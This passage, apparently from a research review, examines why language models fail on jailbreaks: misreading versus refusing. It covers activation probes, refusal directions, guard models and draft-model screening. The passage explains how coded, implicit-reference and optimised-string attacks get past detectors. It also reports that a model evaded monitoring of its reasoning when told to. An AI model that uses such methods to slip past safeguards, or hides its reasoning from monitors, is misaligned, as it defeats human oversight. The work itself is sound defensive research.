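The second and third tests measure the same quantity in different ways, so researchers can use each to check the other. If the results differ, either the twins are a poor match or the model refuses some of them. For example, if Model B refused 30% of the twins it understood, its result on the second test would fall to 63%, while its result on the third would stay at 90%. Researchers could then tell that Model B refuses some prompts because of their form, whether or not the request is harmful.

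People should also check a sample of the labels for each model separately, because the judge may make different errors on each.

Researchers who lack access to a version without safety training could teach open models to refuse a harmless subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did. This would also avoid producing harmful answers. But refusals learned from a few thousand examples about baking may be easier to overcome than a company's full safety training, so the results would be better evidence about the attack method than about commercial models.

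Finally, the test needs enough requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. Dividing one uncertain success rate by another adds more uncertainty. With 100 requests in each test, the standard error of *w* would be about 17 percentage points for Model A and five for Model B. That is precise enough to distinguish 80% from 35%, but reliably detecting a gap of ten points would take about 1,200 requests per test. Most of the uncertainty comes from Model A, because it understands so few of the prompts that most of its responses contain no information about its safety training.

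## Can a model's internal activations separate understanding from refusal?

A model's response can look the same whether the model refused the prompt or misread it, but its internal activations may differ, and researchers who have the weights can look for that difference. In small open models, they can now distinguish fairly well between a signal that a request is harmful and a signal that the model is about to refuse. They can tell much less from these measurements about whether the model understood the request.

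### Activations, probes and directions

Activations are the numbers that represent each token inside a model. Angell and colleagues compared them between models. In the studies below, researchers instead look for particular information inside one model. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so they look for combinations of numbers.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation it is given by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, leaving the model unchanged.

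A direction is a similar set of weights, which researchers often find by subtracting one average from another. Suppose a token had only two numbers. The average activation is (4, 3) for questions about cakes and (1, −1) for other questions. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new question with the activation (3, 2) then scores

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4

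The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2, with a midpoint of 2.3, so the new question falls on the cake side. Many studies divide the score by the length of the activation, which gives the cosine similarity. This similarity is 1 if the activation points exactly along the direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A high score shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs (called steering) and check whether the response changes as expected.

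In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to refusal by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made chat models refuse harmless instructions. From this and a reverse test, in which they removed the direction, they concluded that it is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. However, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, other researchers have since found families of directions that can produce refusals.

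Chat models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two groups differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse. A direction calculated from them could represent either property.

### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

Ball and colleagues studied four chat models from 2023 and 2024: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They used 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well on a model, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average change in the model's activations when they added the jailbreak to a request.

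They then took 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model responded. Averaged over all types, each vector left at most 14% of the prompts working, and on Qwen most left none. Even the vectors from nonsense strings and persona prompts each stopped prompts of the other type. A random vector of the same length left between 57% and 71% of the prompts working, so disturbing the model explains some, but not most, of the effect. The random vector also tended to garble the responses, whereas most jailbreak vectors produced direct refusals.

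Ball and colleagues reasonably infer that the different jailbreaks share a component, but that component may be unrelated to how the model represents the request's harmfulness. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activations back towards those of the plain request, which the model refuses. If every successful jailbreak weakens the refusal signal, subtracting any of their vectors will restore it.

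Ball and colleagues derived a harmfulness score by comparing a model's activations on harmful questions with those on harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. Successful jailbreaks usually lowered this score at the end of the prompt, but the size of the drop did not predict success. The largest drops tended to come from two attacks that surround the request with unrelated writing tasks, yet one of these worked for only 30% of requests to Qwen. A persona prompt that barely lowered the score on the same model worked for 97%. The researchers therefore suggest that some jailbreaks succeed even though the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

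An attack that splits the request into pieces had a measured success rate of 85% on Qwen, but the researchers read the responses and found that the model often just repeated the harmful question. A judge had evidently counted these failures to answer as successes. The researchers excluded the attack from the analysis for Qwen, and for MPT for the same reason. This removed half of the study's evidence on implicit references, where the model has to piece the request together.

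### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed the ambiguity by measuring activations at both the last token of the user's request and the last token that the chat format adds after the request, just before the model starts to respond. They used the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

At each place, the researchers calculated the average activation for harmful requests that the model had refused and for harmless requests that it had answered. They then scored other prompts by which average they were closer to:

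score = cosine similarity to refused harmful − cosine similarity to answered harmless

The model's mistakes help separate harmfulness from refusal, because it answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the end of the request, activations for the harmful requests it answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and those for the harmless requests it refused were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the markers, both results reversed. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the markers whether the model will refuse.

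Next, they took a harmfulness direction from the first place and a refusal direction from the second. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama-2. Steering with either could make Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had much less effect on the other two models.

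Since both directions could cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For the cake assistant, a similar test would follow a question about fixing a brake with "Is this about cake?" Adding a signal that means "cake" should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding one that only makes the assistant decline should leave it at "No".

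Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers for harmless requests to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. These results are the study's best evidence. Adding the harmfulness direction made a model decline in one setting and say "Certainly" in another, so the direction can't simply make negative words more likely. A change in the model's representation of how harmful the request is explains both responses.

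### Three ways to go wrong

Researchers can use two signals to sort a model's mistakes into three cases. The model may comply because it didn't detect the harm, comply despite detecting it, or refuse without detecting any.

Zhao and colleagues' results show how common each case was. The researchers used the harmfulness score as a detector on jailbreak prompts that had worked, plain harmful requests that the model had answered, and harmless requests that it had refused. The table restates their results as the share of each type of prompt that the score classed as harmful.

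| Prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings, answered | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Jailbreak templates, answered | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording, answered | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |
| Plain harmful requests, answered | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless requests, refused | 0% | 21.5% | 8.4% |

In the first four rows, a high figure means that the model usually represented the request as harmful but answered anyway, most clearly with optimised strings. Persuasion more often lowered the harmfulness score, as Zhao and colleagues emphasise, though on Qwen2 templates did so more than persuasion. The last row covers refusals where the model did not represent the request as harmful, which were the usual kind of mistaken refusal on all three models.

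Two later studies also found models that detected harm internally but did not refuse. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger score partway through the model but still got a harmful answer. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examined 23 languages. A harmfulness direction taken from widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, even where the models had stopped refusing. The signal was often weaker in low-resource languages, and strengthening it restored refusals in many cases. This suggests that the models at least partly understood the harm, but their safety training did not make them act on it.

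"Registering harm" may mean several things. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal with moral judgement, meaning whether the model approves or disapproves of what a text describes. In OLMo-3 7B, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of what influenced it lay outside the representations that distinguish moral from neutral text. This causal result is based on 42 pairs of requests and one model, and Llama-3.1 8B seemed to draw on moral content more broadly. If the result holds, a model could represent what is wrong with a request in some detail while its refusals depend on a cruder cue that indirect wording might not trigger.

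A model may refuse a request without recognising harm in it, for example because a harmless request contains alarming words or because the model cannot follow the prompt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared the activation directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was underspecified. Activations might therefore show which kind of refusal a bare "I can't help with that" is. But steering with the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the kinds of refusal may be easier to tell apart than to control separately.

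### Harm that appears during the answer

The three cases assume that the model has finished assessing the request by the end of the prompt. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found signs that this is often untrue. For three kinds of successful jailbreak, they measured both signals in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the response.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Signals in response |
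|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | Both high |
| Reworded request | Low | High | Both high |
| Request disguised in code | Low | Low | Both moderate |

In the middle row, the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. This does not fit the simple scheme, and it is an exception to the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction during the prompt.

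A model that answers a disguised request must have recovered its meaning at some point. A low harm signal at the end of the prompt may therefore mean only that the model had not yet finished and could do the rest while writing its answer.

Chua and colleagues go further and conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it. They measured harm in responses by comparing harmful answers with answers to safe requests, so their measure might largely reflect the subject of the text already written. The weaker signal for requests in code would fit this, if the answers to those requests looked less like ordinary harmful prose. Harmless answers on the same subjects and in the same format would be a useful comparison.

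### What a probe may be measuring instead

A probe can use any feature that distinguishes its training examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified over 98% of new prompts from the collections they had been trained on, but recognised between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

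Random guessing would have found half, so the probes must have learned something misleading. They may have learned the form of the sentences, since the harmless training examples were instructions and one of the harmful sets consisted of questions. A probe that learned to distinguish questions from instructions would classify nearly any harmful instruction as harmless.

Further tests support this kind of explanation. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent, such as making bread, but kept the grammar. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded the same innocent requests, the probes classified at least 83% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing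 words such as "kill".

Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score did much better on harmless requests that models had refused, classing most of them as harmless. But these requests came from a collection called XSTest, and the pool from which they drew their harmless examples included other XSTest requests, so some of the success could come from recognising the collection's style. They also report that their detector can fail on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The objection about style applies less to the experiment with "Certainly" and "No", because it tested how the direction affected the model's judgement.

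A probe that detects only harm should be unable to tell two collections of harmless requests apart. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests this and reports the results as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. A probe in an early layer scored 0.87 on two harmless collections and only 0.64 on harmful against harmless requests, so it was mostly detecting topics. A probe in a middle layer scored 0.79 and 0.93 on the same comparisons, which suggests that it detected harm but also something else. This second probe flagged 89 of 100 plain harmful requests and none of 300 that an attacker had adapted. The attacks may have changed whatever else the probe relied on, so this result doesn't show that the model represented all 300 as harmless.

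The same caution applies across languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that representations of harmfulness degrade in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts are hard to tell from the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues' result might partly depend on harmless prompts that were easier to tell apart from the harmful ones.

Steering experiments also need controls, because a refusal after steering is not enough to show that the researchers found the model's representation of harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried to restore refusals under an attack that supplies the start of the model's answer. Adding harm-related activations worked better than adding random ones, by 34 points on one model and 17 on another, but the random ones accounted for a third to a half of the total effect. Replacing the activations entirely restored refusals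 every time, even when the replacements came from a harmless prompt.

### Was the reference resolved?

Suppose the cake assistant reads a recipe that never names the dish, and a probe for cake gives a low score. The assistant may have failed to identify the dish, or it may have identified a pancake and not counted pancakes as cakes. The probe may also respond only to the word "cake" and miss a reference that the assistant resolved correctly. Similarly, a low harmfulness score alone doesn't show whether the model misread the request, understood it but judged it harmless, or recognised the harm without the probe detecting it.

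*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) proposes tracking the score across layers. If early layers represent words and later ones combine them into meaning, a concealed request should look more harmful in later layers. The average score for harmful prompts rose from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless prompts stayed near zero. But an average over a general set of prompts doesn't show that the rise comes from resolving references, and a low, flat score would still be ambiguous.

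What is missing is a second probe for the meaning of the reference, whether or not that meaning is harmful. To rule out tracking words, researchers could use pairs of prompts that contain the same words in a different order:

- The cake is in the tin and the bread is in the bag. How long will the one in the tin keep?
- The bread is in the tin and the cake is in the bag. How long will the one in the tin keep?

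A probe that only detects the word "cake" should give both prompts about the same score. If a probe trained on questions that openly name their subject scores the first prompt higher for cake and the second higher for bread, the model has probably resolved the reference. Researchers could then interpret the two probes' results together.

| Probe for the referent | Probe for the forbidden subject | Likely explanation |
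|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unclear | Low | The model did not resolve the reference |
| Correct | Low | The model resolved it and considered it allowed, or the second probe missed it |
| Correct | High | The model resolved it and registered that it was forbidden |
| Wrong or unclear | High | The second probe is reacting to something else, such as wording |

The second row remains ambiguous. Researchers could first test the probe on questions that name the subject openly. If the assistant treats pancakes as allowed, a working probe should give a high score to a plain question about cake and a low score to one about pancakes. If the score for cake falls only when the reference is implicit, even though the first probe shows that the model resolved it, steering could help show whether the problem lies in the model or the probe. Researchers could add the direction for the forbidden subject to the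 model's activations and ask the assistant whether the question is about something it may discuss.

Another approach is to turn an activation into text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model reads text reconstructed from an activation and describes the request, and a judge scores the description from 0 to 4. A description with the right general topic but the wrong goal or target gets 2, and only one with the same goal and target gets 4. This scale would distinguish a model that registered "baking" from one that registered "this cake". However, if the reconstructed text still contains the separate pieces of the request, the model reading it might resolve the reference itself, and researchers would credit the original model with understanding it did not have. The pairs with reordered words would not remove that risk, but checking whether the reconstruction names the referent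 outright could reduce it.

Researchers should take both measurements at several points, from the end of the prompt through the first part of the response, and compare them with behavioural controls for the same prompts, such as responses to harmless versions. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows why the measurements and controls should be matched. It tested comprehension by having models summarise the harmful goal in English, and separately audited 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% of these answers were real refusals, while 51.5% were deflections or language-related failures. Because the comprehension test and the audit used different outputs, the study can link poor comprehension to low harm only across models and languages. Recording activations during the response would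 let researchers make the link for each prompt.

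## What do differences in understanding mean for safeguards?

Developers often add a guard model, a separate model that screens the main model's prompts or responses. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a safeguard must be at least as capable as the model it protects. Otherwise an attacker can write a prompt that the main model understands and the safeguard does not. If the cake assistant can work out that a recipe describes a cake but its guard cannot, the guard will let the question through.

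Huang and colleagues tested this argument with their invented codes and found that even a guard as capable as the main model did little to stop the attack.

### Guards weaker than the model, and equal to it

The main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each guard was a general-purpose model told to check the whole conversation for unsafe content, once before Sonnet answered and once after. Huang and colleagues tried each HarmBench request in up to six codes. They also sent 100 clearly harmless requests in code, once each.

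| Guard | Attack success rate | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

The Haiku guard evidently reacted to the code, not to what the requests meant. Huang and colleagues treat this as a failure, but some developers might accept it, since few people have a good reason to write to an assistant in an invented code. The experiment did not measure how often the guard blocks plain English. The same policy would not work for implicit references, such as an "it" with an unstated meaning, because they are part of ordinary language and appear in most recipes.

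The GPT-4o-mini guard may have done no better than chance. If it blocked 12% of coded conversations regardless of their content, and each successful request had worked in only one of its six codes, the success rate would have fallen by 12% of 73.8, or about nine points, which is the drop Huang and colleagues observed.

The Sonnet guard blocked no harmless requests, so it was responding to content. But it lowered the success rate by only ten points. A request counted as a success if any one of its six attempts got through, so this drop doesn't directly measure the share of harmful responses the guard blocked. If each successful request had worked in only one code, the guard would have blocked about 14% of the harmful responses. If each had worked in all six, and the guard judged each attempt independently, it would have blocked about 72%. The published figures don't show where in this range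 the guard falls, but the difference matters little to an attacker who can keep trying.

Huang and colleagues were surprised that a guard of equal ability did not help more, but this result follows from both of their candidate explanations for the attack. If decoding overloads Sonnet, a second copy has to decode the same text while judging it. If Sonnet's safety training never covered harmful requests in such codes, the second copy has the same gap. A guard therefore needs to recognise harm in the disguised text as well as read it. The Sonnet guard also tripled the cost of running the system, which needed three calls to the model instead of one.

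The experiment covers only one main model and one kind of code. The guards were general models following instructions, and a guard trained on coded requests might do better. Still, the result shows that matching the main model's ability is not enough.

### Detectors that look at the parts

Wu and colleagues tried three detectors from JailbreakBench on implicit-reference prompts they had used against GPT-4o. The first measures how improbable the wording is. The second, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and compares the responses. The third, Erase-and-Check, deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains.

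GPT-4o refused 10% of the prompts without any detector, as counted by a keyword rule. The refusal rate was 8% to 9% with the first two detectors, which is no real change for about 100 prompts. With Erase-and-Check, it was 4% on the opening prompts and 30% on the longer conversations that followed.

These detectors look for features that an implicit-reference prompt lacks. Its wording is fluent, so a test for improbable text doesn't flag it. Its meaning survives a few typing errors, whereas an optimised string usually stops working when a character changes. Deleting text helps when harmless padding surrounds an openly harmful request, but here the harm comes from how the parts connect.

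For example, a filter for the cake assistant might check one sentence at a time. "Whisk the eggs with the sugar and fold in the flour" could begin several recipes, and "Pour it into a lined tin and bake for half an hour" could be about a terrine. Neither sentence alone would trigger the filter, and deleting either one would remove the evidence that together they describe a cake.

Erase-and-Check probably did better on the longer conversations because those conversations included GPT-4o's earlier answers, which may have stated openly what the prompt only implied. If so, a filter that reads the whole conversation has an advantage even if it is poor at resolving references, but only after the model has begun to comply. Wu and colleagues did not test the detectors on harmless conversations, so it is unknown how often the detectors would block harmless requests.

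### Training a model to state the user's intention

A guard that reads an indirect prompt has to recover its meaning and judge it in one step. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) separated these tasks by training models to write down what the user wants before answering. Given the recipe, the cake assistant would first write that the user is asking about a baked cake and then decline.

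Yeo and colleagues gave a stronger model 100 disguised harmful requests along with their plain versions. For each pair, the model wrote an explanation of how the disguised request led back to the plain one, followed by a safe reply. The researchers trained the open models on these examples and on five times as many harmless instructions, which also came with statements of intention. The statements do not label a request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead a trained model to refuse a harmless request.

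The table gives attack success rates on 100 JailbreakBench requests for three kinds of attack. One uses another model to rewrite the request repeatedly, another uses a fixed template to set the request inside a story, and the third adds text optimised by a search. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model gave the response the maximum harmfulness score of 10. The middle results column is for an older defence that only instructs the model to analyse the intention behind the request.

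| Model and attack | No added defence | Instructed to analyse intention | Trained to state intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, rewriting | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, story | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, optimised text | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, rewriting | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, story | 63% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, optimised text | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting | 98% | 60% | 40% |
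| GPT-4.1 mini, story | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, optimised text | 63% | 48% | 0% |

The training lowered the success rate in every row and usually worked much better than the instruction. But because the cut-off is strict, the success rate leaves out some remaining harm. On Qwen, optimised text succeeded for 49% of requests, but the average score over all requests was 7.5. The other 51 responses must have averaged about 5, so many of them were not clean refusals.

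The search for optimised text was also at a disadvantage against the trained models. The search is normally guided by the probability of a compliant opening, but a trained model always opens with the intention. Yeo and colleagues had the search check for refusal phrases instead, which is a much cruder guide. An attacker who designed a search for these models might do better than the results in the table.

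Yeo and colleagues compared their method with ordinary safety training, which helped little but used only plain harmful requests. This doesn't show whether the stated intentions protect the model or whether practice with disguised requests would be enough. A better comparison would pair the same 100 disguised requests with refusals and leave out the intentions.

Another experiment by Yeo and colleagues does suggest that the statements of intention matter. They gave the original models the intentions written by the trained models, along with the jailbreak prompts. This made the attacks much less successful on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. It helped Qwen much less, which they attribute to Qwen's weaker safety training. Understanding a harmful request protects a model only if the model tends to refuse such requests.

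Any loss in ability was modest. On three reasoning tests, Llama's scores fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points, Qwen's stayed level or rose by up to 1.9, and GPT-4.1 mini's changed by at most 1.3 in either direction. Every response also becomes longer, because the model has to write the intention first.

Yeo and colleagues found that Llama and GPT-4.1 mini mistakenly refused fewer of 250 harmless XSTest requests that contain alarming words. For example, when a user asked how to "smash" an exam, the trained model wrote that the user wanted to do well. For comparison, they tested two ready-made classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard 3. The rewriting attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the moderation tool caused many more mistaken refusals.

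Yeo and colleagues left out ciphers and attacks that use worked examples, because these succeeded less than half the time on the undefended models. They did not test implicit references either. The method should suit those well, because the model must resolve the reference to state the intention. But a model that cannot resolve it will state the wrong intention and then have no reason to refuse if a later part of the conversation makes the meaning clearer.

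The statements could also help researchers tell a misreading from a refusal. If the cake assistant writes that the user is asking about a hot tin, it has probably misread the question. This evidence comes from the same response that the judge is labelling, unlike the results of a separate comprehension test. Its reliability depends on how closely the statement matches the model's actual interpretation, and a model could learn to state an innocent intention for a harmful request and then answer it.

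### Screening prompts with a small draft model

A guard can usually recognise a harmful answer more easily than a disguised request. But waiting for the main model's answer is slow, and wasteful if the guard then blocks it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a very small model answer first. If a jailbreak prompt transfers from the main model to the small one, the small model's drafts will show that the prompt is dangerous.

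In the main tests, the draft model had either 125 or 135 million parameters and wrote 20 draft responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, judged each draft together with the prompt. If it judged at least four of the 20 drafts (more than 15%) unsafe, the system refused the prompt without running the main model. A refusal by the draft model also counted as a warning sign.

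This can work even when transfer is unreliable. Harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe draft, so even a few unsafe drafts suggest that a prompt is not harmless. If each draft independently has a 35% chance of being unsafe, the probability that at least four of the 20 will be unsafe is 96%. That probability falls to 59% if each draft has a 20% chance, and to 13% if each has a 10% chance. These figures are approximate because drafts of the same prompt tend to resemble one another.

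Cai and colleagues tested the system on jailbreak prompts optimised against three large open models. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone, the 125M draft model reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4%. The reduction was 57% for an attack that adds an optimised string to a plainly worded request, but only 7.74% for one that evolves a more natural disguise. The disguised prompts also transferred much less often to the small models.

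The system took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while a guard that waited for Llama-3 70B to finish answering took over 100 seconds on one set of prompts. The draft model also missed 17.4% fewer attacks on average than the slower guard, but the standard deviation was 44.7%, so it probably did worse in some of the tests.

On ordinary harmless questions covering writing, reasoning and general knowledge, the system was right 98% of the time, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone. An appendix gives 95% for a more permissive setting, which should have produced fewer false alarms, so the true rate of mistaken refusals may be nearer 5% than 2%. Harmless requests with alarming words, like those Yeo and colleagues used, would be a harder test.

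### Does the draft model need to understand the prompt?

Cai and colleagues did not test prompts that the draft model cannot understand, but the system's design suggests that it would miss many of them. Suppose a small draft model screens prompts for the cake assistant and misreads "it" as the tin. The draft model will write 20 descriptions of a hot tin, and the guard will pass them all. The question will then reach the assistant, which will understand it.

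The results for the two attacks are consistent with this. An optimised string added after a harmful request leaves the request in ordinary words, so even a tiny model can continue it. A more elaborate disguise requires a more capable draft model. The low transfer rate might instead come from overfitting to the large model, the explanation Cai and colleagues prefer. Testing harmless prompts in the same style would help decide between the two explanations.

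The comparison of 59 small models provides more direct evidence. One kind of long prompt never worked on the smallest SmolLM2 but often worked on the largest. A draft model with the same limits as the smallest model would give no warning about those prompts.

Cai and colleagues argue that it is difficult for attackers to find prompts that work on the main model but not on the draft model, because the two models divide text into tokens differently. They did not run such an attack, and their argument applies mainly to searches over tokens. The difference in tokenization does not protect against a prompt that is too hard for the draft model. Huang and colleagues' codes show that an attacker can adjust difficulty without access to a model's tokens or weights.

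A larger draft model would understand more but run more slowly. A developer could find out how large it needs to be by giving harmless implicit-reference prompts to draft models of several sizes and recording how often each resolves the reference. The system could also send a prompt to a stronger guard when the draft is incoherent or off-topic. This would keep computation low for most prompts, though harmless prompts that confuse the draft model would need the extra check too.

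### What developers reported in 2026

The defences above come from experiments on models that are now at least a year old. Developers' own reports on newer models describe several layers of protection, some of which use more context than a single prompt.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. It also uses classifiers outside the model, and for GPT-5.6 it had already added classifiers that read the model's activations.

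Astra probably understood these requests, since OpenAI describes it as much more capable than Sol at cyber tasks. But the refusal rate does not show how many of the other 8.5% of responses were harmful, because a response can be harmless without containing a refusal. The announcement also gives no results for harmless prompts in the same form, so it is unclear how much of the rise in refusals came from recognising harm and how much from refusing prompts in that form more often, whether or not they were harmful.

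OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, reports that Astra is also more robust over longer interactions and that it handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. This includes severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Implicit-reference prompts fit that description, but the overview does not name the attack or give a separate figure for it.

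OpenAI has also extended some of its screening beyond a single conversation. For users it considers high-risk, its monitoring uses more context, and the model refuses a wider range of requests. The added context addresses a weakness of filters that check only the latest message, which may refer to the subject only as "it". These measures also inconvenience legitimate users, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

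OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. These tests concerned the model's own misbehaviour, not jailbreak prompts, but they matter for defences that rely on a model's written intentions. Developers cannot assume a more capable model will state its reasoning, or the user's intention, as openly as an older one.

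Anthropic's results for multi-turn conversations show less change between models. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in these tests, although its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, further improved how it handled harmful requests. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new adversarial behaviour. Such updates keep a test relevant, but a developer then has to run the older model on the updated test to compare it with the newer one.

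All of these are developers' assessments of their own models. An outside group could check these assessments only with the same prompts, or at least the same access to the models.

### From one model to its successor

The same defence can protect one model much better than another. After Yeo and colleagues' training, optimised text succeeded on 7% of requests to Llama and 49% of requests to Qwen, although the two models were trained in almost the same way. A model's successor may have new training data, new abilities and different safety training, so its developer has to test it afresh, even though it is usually more like its predecessor than Qwen is like Llama.

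How much a failed attack on an earlier model reveals about its successor depends on why the attack failed. If the earlier model understood the prompt and refused, and the developer has kept the same safety training, there is some reason to expect the successor to refuse too. The failure is almost no evidence about the successor if the earlier model misread the prompt. Huang and colleagues pointed out that later models may be able to learn codes that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not use.

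Upgrading a model without upgrading its guard can make disguised attacks more successful. Suppose the current model understands 40 of 100 disguised harmful requests and refuses half of those. The guard understands the same 40 requests and blocks three-quarters of the 20 harmful answers, so five get through. A successor understands 90 of the requests and still refuses half. Five of its answers to the original 40 requests get through, but so do all 25 of its answers to the other 50, because the guard doesn't understand them. The success rate rises from 5% to 30%, even though the model is no more likely to comply with a request it understands.

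OpenAI runs what it calls regression tests, which check that a new model resists the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This is sensible because models with similar representations tend to share vulnerabilities, so a prompt that worked on the previous model is worth trying on the next. But a collection of successful jailbreaks leaves out prompts that failed only because no model could yet understand them.

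Developers could also keep those prompts, labelled as misreadings, and run them on each new model and each new guard. They could use harmless prompts of the same form to detect when a model has begun to understand that form. After that, its refusals of the harmful versions would be evidence about its safety training.
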